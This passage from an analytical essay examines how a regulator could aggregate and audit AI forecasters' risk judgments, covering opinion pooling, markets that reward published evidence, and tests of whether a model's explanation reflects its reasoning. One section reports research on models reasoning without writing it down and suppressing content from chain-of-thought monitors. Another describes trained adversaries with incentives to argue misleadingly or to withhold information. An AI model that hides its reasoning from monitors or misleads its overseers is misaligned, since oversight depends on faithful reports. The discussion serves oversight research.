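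A better voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee a group complete and consistent judgments if it must accept any consistent set of individual opinions, treat all members alike, and decide every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. It can vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion and overrule a majority on one of the premises.

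A court that votes only on liability will have trouble explaining its verdict. Most of the judges think there was a contract and most think the defendant broke it, so no reason for finding him not liable has majority support. An agency could have the same problem if its evaluators voted only on whether to pause a laboratory. Most might find that the model has a dangerous capability, and most might find that its safeguard has failed, yet most might still oppose a pause. Voting on the premises instead would give the agency reasons, but it could also produce a decision that every evaluator thinks is wrong, as with the pay rise.

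The conflict can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. An agency that ruled on a model's capabilities in one month and on its safeguards in another would likewise have to keep its rulings consistent.

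### Nine percent or twenty-five

List and Pettit deal only with yes-or-no judgments, but probabilities raise the same difficulty. Suppose a disaster will happen if and only if a model has a dangerous capability and its safeguard fails. Carla gives a 90% probability to the capability and 10% to the failure. Dan gives 10% to the capability and 90% to the failure. Both treat the capability and the failure as independent, so each multiplies the two probabilities and gets a 9% chance of disaster.

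Carla and Dan both put the chance of the disaster at 9%, so the mean, median, maximum and geometric mean of odds are all 9%. If the agency averages their answers on each premise first, it gets 50% for the capability and 50% for the failure, and multiplying these gives 25%. A trigger at 10% would fire at 25% but not at 9%. Publishing each forecaster's forecast of the disaster wouldn't reveal that they disagree about both premises, because the two forecasts are identical.

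A standard identity explains the gap:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance is the average, across forecasters, of each one's deviation from the mean on the first premise times their deviation on the second. Carla is 40 points above the mean on the capability and 40 points below it on the failure, and Dan is the reverse, so the covariance is −0.16. Subtracting 0.16 from 0.25 leaves 0.09. If Carla had said 90% to both premises and Dan 10% to both, the covariance would be +0.16. Their forecasts of the disaster would be 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%, but averaging each premise and multiplying the results would still give 25%. Pooling the premises can therefore lower the estimated risk as well as raise it.

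Which figure is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. There are four possibilities for who is right:

| Right about the capability | Right about the safeguard | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | Carla | 90% × 10% = 9% |
| Carla | Dan | 90% × 90% = 81% |
| Dan | Carla | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| Dan | Dan | 10% × 90% = 9% |

Perhaps Carla and Dan disagree only about how skilled the model is. A skilled model could help someone make a pathogen, but it would also be good at recognizing and refusing dangerous requests. Carla thinks the model is skilled and Dan thinks it isn't. One of them is then right about both premises, so only the first and last rows are possible and the answer is 9%. Averaging the premises would mix Carla's capable model with Dan's weak safeguard, a combination neither of them believes in.

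Alternatively, Carla and Dan may have read different test results on the capability and disagree about the safeguard for unrelated reasons. Knowing who is right about one premise then doesn't help us tell who is right about the other. If all four rows are equally likely, the probability of disaster is their average, 25%.

The agency may also know who is better informed. If Carla ran the capability tests and Dan tested the safeguard, it should trust each of them on what they tested, which gives 81%. If their roles were reversed, the same approach gives 1%. Nobody could choose among these figures from the two 9% forecasts alone.

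*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) develops a general theory of pooling premises first. Classic approaches usually require a group's probability for an event to depend only on its members' probabilities for that event, so Carla and Dan's two 9% forecasts alone would determine the group's answer. Dietrich and List drop this requirement for events that follow from more basic ones. They show that, under various assumptions, the group must either take a weighted average of its members' probabilities for each premise or at least use the same formula for every premise. Someone still has to decide which events are basic, and that choice can change the result, as can the wording of the question.

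AI forecasters sometimes reason from premises in this way. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test of one such system, which gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, citing a "tough conjunctive chain of requirements". An agency could ask its evaluators for the probability of each requirement in such a chain. That would expose a disagreement like Carla and Dan's without requiring either to disclose a full argument. The agency could also score some of these probabilities even if no disaster ever happens, because tests can show whether a model has a capability or a safeguard fails.

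### Whether reasons are worth more than the number

In *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, Schwarz (2024) argues that the facts, reasons and models behind a forecast are often more valuable than the forecast itself. He runs FutureSearch, a company whose AI forecasting system supplies such rationales, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

Schwarz complains that published forecasts usually leave out the rationale. When 50 superforecasters estimated how COVID-19 began, the report mentioned that they had used base rates, scientific evidence and the views of intelligence agencies, but not what any of these were. He puts much of the blame on tournaments. Organizers need dozens of questions to tell the best forecasters from the lucky ones, so participants can't spend long on each one. In one project on the risk of human extinction from AI, participants averaged 55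 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half per question.

Schwarz wants forecasters to list their key facts with sources and to build simple models, such as the chance that a bill passes each committee and vote. Readers who disagree with one number can then replace it and see how the conclusion changes. He thinks this matters most where forecasts are least reliable. Forecasts on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.182 on AI questions, compared with 0.11 on all questions. Schwarz also cites *Probability Is Not A Substitute For Reasoning*, by Ben Landau-Taylor of the research firm Bismarck Analysis, which argues that pooled forecasts of events like the arrival of human-level AI fall far short of the conditions under which pooling is useful.

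Readers of Schwarz's post argued both sides. One recalled that Dominic Cummings, an adviser to the British prime minister during the pandemic, had found explanations of how the virus was spreading more useful than forecasts of case numbers, because the explanations helped officials work out what to do. A regulator faces the same difficulty after a trigger fires, since the right remedy depends on what raised the forecast.

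Another reader defended forecasts given without reasons, arguing that people use weather forecasts without studying the calculations because the forecasts have a good record. Numbers also show when opinion has shifted, and people who don't trust Metaculus on the date of human-level AI have still learned something from how far its forecast has moved. Schwarz agreed that detecting shifts was probably the best use of numbers alone. A shift may be all that a regulator needs to begin an inspection. The reader also thought that numbers reveal where people disagree and should compare their reasons, but two people can both arrive at 9% for opposite reasons, and their numbers won't reveal that disagreement.

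Reasons can also improve the pooled forecast, as one of Schwarz's employees pointed out. Suppose two analysts each tell a president that a terrorist leader is 70% likely to be in a certain house. If the odds were even to begin with and the analysts relied on unrelated evidence, each report multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the combined odds are 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both analysts relied on the same informant, the probability is still 70%. No formula that uses only the two numbers can distinguish these cases, but one sentence from each analyst about their sources would be enough to do so.

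Rationales also have drawbacks. They take time to write, and the people with the best ones may not want to share them. A reader said the people who best understand how to build human-level AI either fear speeding it up or hope to build it first. A rationale can also be persuasive but wrong. Schwarz praises a 2019 contest in which pairs of people with opposite views on a controversy wrote a joint summary of the evidence. By his count, four of eight pairs reached a shared conclusion. He infers that their essays would probably persuade the public too. That may be true, but two people can also persuade each other of something false. One reader proposed assessing whether the evidence established each important claim or only suggested it, and sealing that assessment before anyone knows the outcome, so that nobody later mistakes a lucky guess for sound reasoning.

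Even a perfect written rationale would not replace everything people gain from forecasting. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) compares asking an AI for a forecast to asking it for an essay. However good the essay, the person who asked for it has missed the experience of thinking the subject through. He writes that scenario planning is useful partly because it brings experts and decision makers together to think about possible futures in a structured way. He also cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues finding that people who take part in forecasting tournaments tend to become less politically polarized.

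Officials who had thought through several ways a biological disaster could happen would probably respond better to an alarm than officials who had only watched a dashboard. But they could get this practice by making their own forecasts alongside the AI evaluators', and the trigger could still depend on whichever forecasts were more accurate.

### Paying traders to publish their evidence

If reasons are valuable, an agency could pay for them. One reader of Schwarz's post wanted websites to add an "update your forecast" button to comments, so that commenters would gain prestige for changing readers' minds, and more if the changes improved forecasts. The reader expected people to find ways to game it. Researchers have proposed more formal versions of the idea, but each creates its own incentives for gaming.

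Osipov and Osipov (2022), in *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence*, designed a prediction market that rewards traders for explaining themselves. Every expert receives the same amount of play money and trades contracts on a proposition. When trading ends, a random draw decides whether the contracts pay, and nobody checks whether the proposition is true. The probability of payment equals the final price, so if the market closes at 60 cents, each contract has a 60% chance of paying $1.

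Suppose the price is 30 cents, and Elena has evidence that would convince the other experts that the proposition is 60% likely. She buys ten contracts for $3 and then publishes her evidence. The others trade on it and the market closes at 60 cents, so her contracts are worth $6 on average. If she had kept the evidence to herself, the price would have stayed at 30 cents and she could only have expected to break even.

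In an example from Osipov and Osipov, exactly one of three outcomes has happened, and a contract pays $1 if it was the first. Experts with no special knowledge set the price at 33 cents. Someone who knows that the second outcome did not happen buys contracts and publishes what they know, which raises the price to 50 cents. Someone who can rule out the third does the same, and the price reaches $1. Outsiders can then read the evidence as well as the price.

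Osipov and Osipov proved that an expert in their simplified model does best to disclose everything and trade on her honest opinion if she expects the others to do the same and can't move the final price through her trades alone. But the model lets experts choose only between silence and full disclosure of verified information. In a real market, Elena could also profit from a misleading argument, because her reward depends on what the others come to believe. Osipov and Osipov reply that experts would give little weight to unsupported claims, and that anyone who can refute a false one can profit by doing so. That protects the market only if someone in it recognizes the error, because the random draw rewards an error everyone shares exactly as it would reward the truth.

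The published evidence accounts for only part of the price. As Osipov and Osipov acknowledge, the price also depends on the background knowledge experts use to interpret that evidence. Nobody earns anything by publishing what everyone already believes, so if five evaluators all started from the same mistaken base rate, none would have a reason to mention it.

The design also fails for Alice and Bob, whose contract paid if exactly one of a model and its filter was new. When all four combinations are equally likely, neither fact alone changes the price, so neither trader gains by publishing theirs.

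The market is attractive for AI oversight mainly because it can pay traders without waiting for a disaster. But its designers based their case on theory and on data from sports prediction markets, and did not test the complete system.

### Paying a model to change a prediction

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a way to train AI systems that also rewards arguments for changing a prediction. One model, the predictor, estimates the probability that a person will answer yes to a question after reading the arguments. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument to change that estimate as much as possible. The predictor revises its estimate, the adversary writes another argument, and this repeats until the estimate settles. The person then answers the question after reading all the arguments.

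The adversary's reward for each argument is the size of the change in the prediction. The predictor's penalty depends on how far each of its predictions is from the person's final answer. Suppose the question is whether a new model is too dangerous to release, and the predictor starts at 20%. The adversary describes a test in which the new model produced instructions for growing a pathogen. The prediction rises to 65%, which earns the adversary 45 points. The adversary then points out that the instructions contained errors that made them useless. The prediction falls to 30%, which earns another 35 points, and no further argument changes it. If the person also settles on 30%, the predictor is penalized for its earlier predictions of 20% and 65%. With enough training, its first prediction should be 30%.

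Hubinger wants an adversary that aims only at the next change in the prediction, because one that planned ahead might release its information in tiny pieces to earn more reward. To discourage lies, he would let the adversary question a saved copy of its earlier self. If this exposed a lie, the prediction would swing back and the adversary would earn the reward for that swing.

After training, Hubinger would discard the adversary and use only the predictor. A regulator who asked about a new model would receive the figure of 30% without any of the arguments. Hubinger recognized that a yes-or-no forecast might not be very useful without an explanation, so he also described a version in which the predictor writes out the answer the person would give. The regulator could then read reasons that a well-informed person would accept. But the predictor is trained to anticipate people's opinions, and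 it might do this by a method that has little to do with those reasons.

A commenter on the post objected that the adversary looks for the most persuasive arguments, which may not be the most relevant. Suppose someone wants to know the sum of 100 numbers. The adversary claims that it picked two at random, 20 and 30, so the sum should be about 2,500. In fact, it chose two of the largest numbers, and the true sum is about 1,000. Hubinger answered that another argument could expose the trick, in which case the adversary would have no lasting incentive to use it.

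The commenter replied that this works only if there is room for all the necessary arguments, and gave an example in which every argument is true. A person wants to know how many coins landed heads, can look at only one coin at a time, and assumes that half of the unseen coins landed heads. If 700 of 1,000 coins landed heads and the adversary can reveal only ten, the person's estimate will stay between 495 and 505.

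*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version with existing language models. One copy of a model, the market maker, stated a claim, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy, the trader, wrote an argument to shift that probability as far as possible, and the market maker then judged again. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of one another. No human took part, so the market maker gave its own opinion instead of predicting a person's. Prompts telling the models what to aim for replaced the rewards.

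Gho and colleagues ran 16 models on five sets of questions and compared each model's last answers with its first. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, accuracy rose by an average of 2.7 points for OpenAI's models, 5.0 for Meta's Llama models and 6.1 for Alibaba's Qwen models. The largest gain was 20 points, by a mid-sized Qwen model on questions about justice, where the OpenAI and Llama models lost about a point on average. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set.

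Gho and colleagues did not compare the trader's arguments with a simple request to reconsider, so some of the gains may have come from giving the model more chances to think. They did find that the method's accuracy was up to 8% higher than that of debate, in which models argue before a judge. They also assumed that the trader would argue in good faith, although its instructions gave it a reason not to. Their stopping rule is far too loose for rare disasters, because it would treat successive forecasts of 1%, 8% and 15% as settled.

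The transcript shows which arguments came before each change in the probability and what reasons the market maker gave for it. The experiment did not test whether the model's stated reasons were the ones that caused the change.

### Paying for information that survives scrutiny

Rewarding people for how much their information seems to help can encourage half-truths. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a buyer who thinks an event is 10% likely and a seller who knows two facts. The first fact alone would raise the buyer's estimate to 40%, but both together would raise it only to 20%. For example, the first fact might be that a model passed a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and the second that the answers were in its training data.

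Suppose the buyer pays according to how much she thinks the information improved her forecast. If she reads only about the test, she moves from 10% to 40%, which seems to her to be worth 0.31 points on the logarithmic score. If she also reads about the training data, she moves only to 20%, which seems to be worth 0.04. The seller therefore mentions the test and leaves out the training data, although anyone who knew both facts would see that 40% is a slightly worse forecast than the 10% she started with.

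Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh build on an earlier market in which a language model reads the information on offer and decides what to buy for its client at the sellers' asking prices. In the new version, the model can go back to the market for help before deciding. It might query the market for reasons to distrust the biology test, and a second seller could offer the fact about the training data. Judging that offer may require another purchase, and so on down to a preset depth.

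The client keeps all the information bought along the way, because losing some of it can lead to a worse choice. For example, a diner can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another that boiling removes the toxins. If the language model discarded the second fact after using it to judge the first, the diner would know only about the toxins and choose rice, although boiled legumes would be healthier.

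The purchases form a fairly complete record of the evidence, because the client's decision can draw only on information the model has bought. An overseer could read the record and notice a missing fact, but the record would not show how much weight each fact received. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for such a market, but their argument that it leads to better decisions is mathematical.

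They propose a different reward for training AI systems to supply new information. Copies of a model take turns adding information, and a human evaluator records what she would decide after each addition. When no copy has more to add, she uses all the information to judge how much each copy improved her decision, and rewards it by that amount minus the cost of its information. In the biology example, the copy that mentioned only the test would lose 0.05 points, and the copy that added the fact about the training data would gain 0.09. Hubinger's adversary would have earned a reward for both changes, because it profits from moving the prediction in either direction.

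Under this payment rule, the first copy does best to offer information that no later copy can profit from challenging, and the others then stay silent. But a later copy can profit from challenging a true warning if the warning is expensive to defend. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a safeguard doesn't work. Another evaluator could easily object that the test was unrealistic, and only a costly experiment would answer the objection. If the experiment costs more than the warning would earn, the first evaluator does better to say nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge this flaw and hope to find a rule that limits the damage. A regulator could offer to pay for such experiments, but it would have to make the offer in advance, since it wouldn't hear about warnings that evaluators had withheld.

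## Whether a model's explanation shows how it made its forecast

People who design schemes that pay forecasters for their reasons assume that forecasters won't volunteer them. AI forecasters give reasons with every forecast at almost no extra cost, but a regulator who reads them still has to work out whether the model used those reasons to reach its forecast.

### A model inside a program

An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program called a scaffold, which gives the model instructions and tools and runs it through a long research process. In *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people whose systems had won prizes in recent forecasting tournaments. The organizers supplied a template that searches the news, prompts the model to act as a professional forecaster, collects several forecasts and takes their mean or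 median. Entrants added to this template. For example, one had a second model criticize each draft, and others let the model choose what to look up next.

One system had to forecast how many places a website would list. It counted 29 dots on an image of the site's map, found that the page dated from 2022, and found on LinkedIn that its author had changed jobs at about the time the updates stopped. It gave 29 a probability of 90%. Anyone can check these facts, but they don't explain why the probability was 90% rather than 75% or 97%.

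Ordinary code can also change a forecast after the model has finished reasoning. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecaster that runs the same model five times and averages the results. If a run submits a probability below 2%, the program raises it to 2%, and the model's written reasons would not explain the change. Aitchison and colleagues' software similarly raises low results to 5%.

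### Seven percent and four reasons

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test that Scott Alexander ran in July 2026. He asked FutureSearch's system about the chances of a project that some philanthropists had started to end respiratory infections. Within two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, each to research part of the question. After five minutes and $8, it gave the 7% forecast that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, with four reasons and 212 sources.

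The first reason was that more than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of work on vaccines has failed. The second was that the project itself expected to need at least five to seven years to bring a product to market. Third, people might not bother to use nasal sprays regularly against a mild illness, and cleaning the air in buildings is expensive and may not work. (A 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant reduction in infections.) Finally, nobody in the United States routinely counts colds, so it would be hard to show that they had halved.

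A reader could accept all four reasons and still not know whether the answer should be 7%. If the project had to clear four independent hurdles, a 51% chance at each would give it about a 7% chance overall, while 30% at each would give under 1% and 70% would give 24%. The explanation includes no probability for any hurdle. It also ends by describing the goal as extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration", so it is unclear whether the 7% allows for such an acceleration.

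The point about counting colds is a reason to doubt that anyone could prove colds had halved, even if they had. The same problem could affect Abaluck's example question, which requires that access to GPT-7 be a substantial factor in a disaster. An evaluator might give a low probability because the cause would probably be impossible to establish, and a regulator could mistake this for evidence that the model is safe.

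Alexander also asked Preseen, a rival system, which answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who said 5–10% depending on how she read the ambiguous wording. Their agreement is some evidence for the number but not for the four reasons, because all three might have started from how rarely ambitious medical projects succeed.

An explanation is plausible if an informed reader would find its reasons convincing, and faithful if those reasons determined the forecast. Suppose the system had assumed that 7% of ambitious health projects reach their goals, and then looked for supporting facts. Every sentence in its explanation could be true, but the system would still have forecast 7% if the ultraviolet trial had succeeded. To find out whether the trial mattered, someone would have to give the system a different trial result and see whether the forecast changed.

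*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between asking why a model gave an answer and asking what steps it took. An example of the first is asking whether the failed trial lowered the forecast, and an example of the second is asking whether the model multiplied probabilities or adjusted a base rate. A regulator choosing a remedy mainly needs to know why the model gave its forecast, because the reasons show what would lower it. Knowing the steps is more useful for predicting which other questions the model will get wrong.

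### Reasoning that models don't write down

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterward, because it can influence that answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only a model's actions and final output, and that longer chains of thought revealed more. This is encouraging for forecasting, where a model may write a great deal before it gives a number.

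But models increasingly solve hard problems without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, warned in December that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

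凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result with a wider set of tasks. It estimated how long a person would need for tasks that Astra completes half the time without written reasoning. That time was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but Astra did too well on the test for a precise measurement. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. In its documentation for Astra, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor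 the model's chain of thought.

Jeffrey Wang and colleagues report in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gathers further evidence of the link with text prediction. If these findings are right, unwritten reasoning will grow as a side effect of making models more capable, even if no developer wants it.

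Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. When UK AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, recent models did so more often than earlier ones, but they still struggled when the text ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this without being told to. Wang and colleagues found that later stages of training, including training on text that other models wrote, can strengthen this control.

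An AI forecaster's searches leave a record whether or not it writes down its reasoning, so an overseer can see which pages it opened. But the step from those pages to a forecast of 7% can stay hidden. That step might take a person only a few minutes, and on other tasks Astra can do work that would take a person much longer without writing out its reasoning. This doesn't prove that forecasters leave the step unwritten when they have room to write, but a regulator can no longer conclude that a model didn't take a step just because it didn't write it down.

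Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its answer. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models where earlier training had made it harder, and it made reasoning more relevant to the final answer in other models. However, reasoning that helps predict a model's answer may not have produced that answer.

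Outsiders often can't read the original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed AI companies' documentation and found that OpenAI gave users summaries of its models' reasoning and that some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary can misrepresent the reasoning, which can itself misrepresent how the model reached its answer. An agency that relied on these models as evaluators would need the companies to provide the full text of the reasoning.

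### Testing a forecast without trusting the explanation

Some tests don't depend on the explanation. The simplest is to ask the system related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. If it gives a 7% chance that colds will halve and, in a separate run, an 85% chance that they won't, the two add up to 92% instead of 100%. At those prices, a trader could buy both contracts for 92 cents and be certain of receiving $1. Similarly, a fall of at least a quarter by 2040 must be at least as likely as a fall of at least a half by the same date.

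A consistency test can also check the stated reasoning. Someone could ask, in separate runs, for the probability that a good treatment arrives in time, that enough people use it if it does, and that colds then halve. If the answers were 30%, 40% and 60%, their product would be 7.2%, close to the 7% forecast, which fits the explanation. If the product were 25%, the system probably didn't get 7% by working through a chain of requirements. The runs have to be separate because a model with the 7% in its context might produce figures to match.

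Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) remark in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that language models "are not very consistent", citing their own earlier work, though models have improved a great deal since. At least one of two contradictory forecasts must be wrong, but a set of forecasts can be consistent even if all of them are wrong. For example, a system that answers 50% to every question will always give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, as consistency requires.

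Another test is to hide a source and run the forecast again, but forecasts vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. In Murphy's system, the standard deviation between runs of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3 percentage points on questions from prediction markets. With that much variation, it takes about 18 runs of each version to distinguish a two-point change from chance. At $8 a run, testing each of FutureSearch's 212 sources separately would cost about $31,000. Removing the evidence for each of the four reasons in turn would take only 90 runs and cost $720.

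A removal test can also miss an important fact. If five articles report the failed ultraviolet trial, hiding one does not change the forecast. Even if the tester hides all five, the forecast may still reflect reports of the trial in the model's training data.

One builder in Dhawka and colleagues' study twice ran something like a removal test by accident. In one case, a bug in his system sometimes overwrote part of the instructions with the wrong text. The models still produced forecasts that didn't look obviously broken, though he thought they were probably much worse. In the other case, he changed the prompt for the step that combined several forecasts, and the model made an entirely new forecast without seeing any of the research. That forecast was much worse than the ones the model was supposed to combine. A model can thus produce a normal-looking forecast when the evidence that should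 support it is missing.

A tester can also change a fact instead of removing it. If the tester edits the ultraviolet trial's result to show a 40% cut in infections, the forecast should rise, but if the tester only shuffles the order of the sources, it should stay about the same. Changing a fact in a laboratory's files would take more work, because the result of a safeguard test might also appear in emails and meeting notes. The tester would have to edit all of them, or the evaluator would see a contradiction and might distrust the altered file.

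### Forecasts copied from people

An AI forecaster can also look up what other people have predicted. Paleka and colleagues point out that people had been betting and writing arguments on the prediction market site Manifold since May 2023 about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model could find the market's probability, repeat it with suitable reasons, and match human accuracy without any forecasting ability.

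Builders often deliberately give their models an existing forecast to start from. Murphy puts the market price into the model's instructions as a starting point, and the three rival systems in his comparison did the same. One builder told Dhawka and colleagues that his system starts from the human forecasters' combined prediction and adjusts it based on how relevant and trustworthy the news is. Several others did something similar until the tournament's organizers cut off access to that prediction.

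Paleka and colleagues propose giving models the human forecast openly and measuring how much they improve on it. Murphy's results allow a similar comparison. On 200 market questions, his system scored 2.3 points better than repeating the market price would have, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Two of its rivals, Grok 4.20 and Foresight, each scored slightly worse than the price on the half of the questions it answered. All these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The systems wrote reasons for their forecasts, but copying the price would have done about as well on these questions.

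A tester could measure how much a single forecast copies the market price by giving the model a false price. If the model forecasts 24% when given a price of 20%, and 54% when given a price of 60%, the forecast moves by three-quarters of the change in price. An explanation that lists four facts about viruses and nasal sprays but doesn't mention the price would leave out the largest influence.

Using a market price is often sensible, and Abaluck wants his evaluators to consult prices. But if an evaluator started from the market price, a regulator would be wrong to treat the evaluator's forecast and the price as independent when they agree. Evaluators would also have to work without the help of market prices on the questions that matter most to Abaluck, because traders can't see the confidential files that evaluators read.

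### Forecasters that keep a record of their beliefs

Murphy's system is designed to make the forecaster's beliefs explicit. After each search, the model updates a short structured record with its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. An overseer can follow the probability through up to ten steps and see what the model had read just before each change.

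In one example, the question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. In one of five runs, the model started at 50% and dropped to 5% because such renamings usually fail. Its forecast rose to 65% after search results reported the order and Google Maps' label change, and stayed there through several more searches. At the last step, the forecast fell to 28% without any new search result. The model wrote that WorldAtlas used fixed map images that take years to update.

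WorldAtlas did not make the change in time, so this run's forecast was the best of the five. But the new reason and the new number appeared in the same step, so we can't tell from the record which came first. The other four runs had missed the point about fixed images. A user would have seen the average of all five runs, 57%, and no single run's reasons explain that number.

Murphy also tested whether the record helps the model. Without it, scores fell by 3 points out of 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 points for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4 did at least as well. For GPT-5.4, the record may document the forecast without helping to produce it. Murphy doesn't know why the models differ.

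One variant comes closer to making the record faithful. The model can normally reread everything it has found so far, but in this variant it sees only the question, its latest record and its latest search result. Anything it learned earlier can therefore affect the forecast only through what it wrote down. On 92 questions, the variant scored 2.4 points higher than the normal version, which could be chance, so the restriction doesn't seem to make the model much less accurate. An overseer could edit a line in the record and see whether the forecast changes.

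The step from the notes to a probability still happens inside the model. Murphy tried replacing it with explicit arithmetic. Gemini 3 Flash rated each search result from 0 to 10 on how typical it would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. If the ratings are 8 and 2, the formula adds 0.5 to each and multiplies the odds by 8.5/2.5 = 3.4, which would raise a forecast of 50% to 77%. Because search results often repeat one another, Murphy also weakened each update. At the best setting he found, the same ratings would raise 50% only to about 61%.

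Anyone could check these sums, but the forecasts were worse. On 80 questions, the best version of the explicit method had a Brier score of 0.117, compared with 0.088 when the model read the same evidence and wrote down a new probability directly. Keeping the initial probability unchanged scored 0.136, so the explicit method achieved less than half of the direct method's improvement. In early trials, Murphy also gave a final model the written reasoning from every run without the probabilities, and it forecast worse than a simple average of the probabilities. Either the final model used the reasoning poorly or the probabilities reflected something that the written reasoning left out.

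### How builders check their own forecasters

People who build forecasting systems have full access to them and a financial reason to understand them, but they rarely run tests like these. Dhawka and colleagues found that the most common way to evaluate a system was to read its forecasts, explanations and logs. One builder called this "vibes-based", and another's system produced 10 megabytes of logs for each forecast. Only two of the 15 builders described rerunning their systems on past questions. One used 30 to 100 questions, at about $1 each, and still found the results very noisy.

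Once a system was running, builders mostly looked closely at forecasts that seemed strange, such as one far from the human consensus. That habit would be dangerous for a regulator. An evaluator that forecasts a 2% chance of a disaster when it should forecast 12% has made a serious mistake, but 2% would look normal, so nobody would read the log.

Readers can still catch factual errors in a model's explanation, whether or not it shows how the model made its forecast. One builder traced his system's worst failure to its misreading of a foreign-language website, and later added a component that checks facts. A reader can find such a mistake by comparing what the explanation quotes with the original source, without knowing how much the mistake affected the forecast.

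A contest that rewards only accuracy also gives builders no reason to keep a step just because outsiders can follow it. One system combined 54 estimates for each question, and another corrected the models' stated confidence by a fixed formula. Both did worse than most of the others in the study. A builder whose system finished in the top five said his elaborate additions usually did worse than "just letting the base model do its thing". The best systems did keep some simple structure, such as fact checks and averages.

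### Rerunning a model and questioning a person

Defenders of AI forecasters can argue that models are easier to inspect than people. Alexander could have asked the human superforecaster how she reached 5–10%, but he couldn't have made her forget the ultraviolet trial and start again, or told 18 identical copies of her that the trial had succeeded. He could do both with a model, and its answers to one version of the question wouldn't affect its answers to the next.

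This advantage weakens the claim that delegation to AI forecasters must hide their methods. The tests show which facts change a forecast, which is what a regulator choosing a remedy most needs to know. They show less about how the evaluator gets from those facts to the forecast. If the forecast falls whenever a certain file is missing, the file matters, but the evaluator might have understood its contents or merely reacted to an alarming word in it. Further edits can distinguish between these two possibilities if someone thinks to try them.

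Human forecasters also have advantages. Someone who distrusts a forecast can ask the forecaster what would change her mind, and she may mention something the questioner hadn't considered. A model can answer the same question, but the tester then has to find out whether its answer is faithful to how it made the forecast. People's explanations can be unfaithful too, and testers can't check them by rerunning the person, as they can with a model.

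Reruns also require preparation. Web pages change and companies retire models, so a forecast may be impossible to reproduce six months later unless the agency has kept the exact model, the scaffold and everything the evaluator read. Abaluck's sealed records could include all of this. A laboratory under a pause could then name a file it considers misleading. The agency could rerun the evaluators without that file and report how far the forecast moved, without showing the laboratory any other company's secrets.

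## Why a conditional forecast may not say what a decision would cause

Rerunning an evaluator shows which files its forecast depends on, but not whether it is the kind of forecast the agency needs. Abaluck's evaluators estimate how likely a disaster is if a laboratory goes ahead with its plans. This is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another happens. An agency deciding whether to let the laboratory go ahead needs a causal forecast, the probability of a disaster if the laboratory went ahead, regardless of what would normally lead it to do so. The two forecasts can support opposite decisions. Economists and bloggers have argued about the difference for years, mostly when discussing a plan to let markets choose policies.

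### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson first proposed decision markets on April 25, 1996, according to his *My Best Idea* (2026). Decision markets are sets of conditional prediction markets whose prices help someone choose an action. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* gives the example of a government that is considering moving its troops. Traders bet on whether there will be a war if the troops move and whether there will be one if they stay, and the government compares the two prices.

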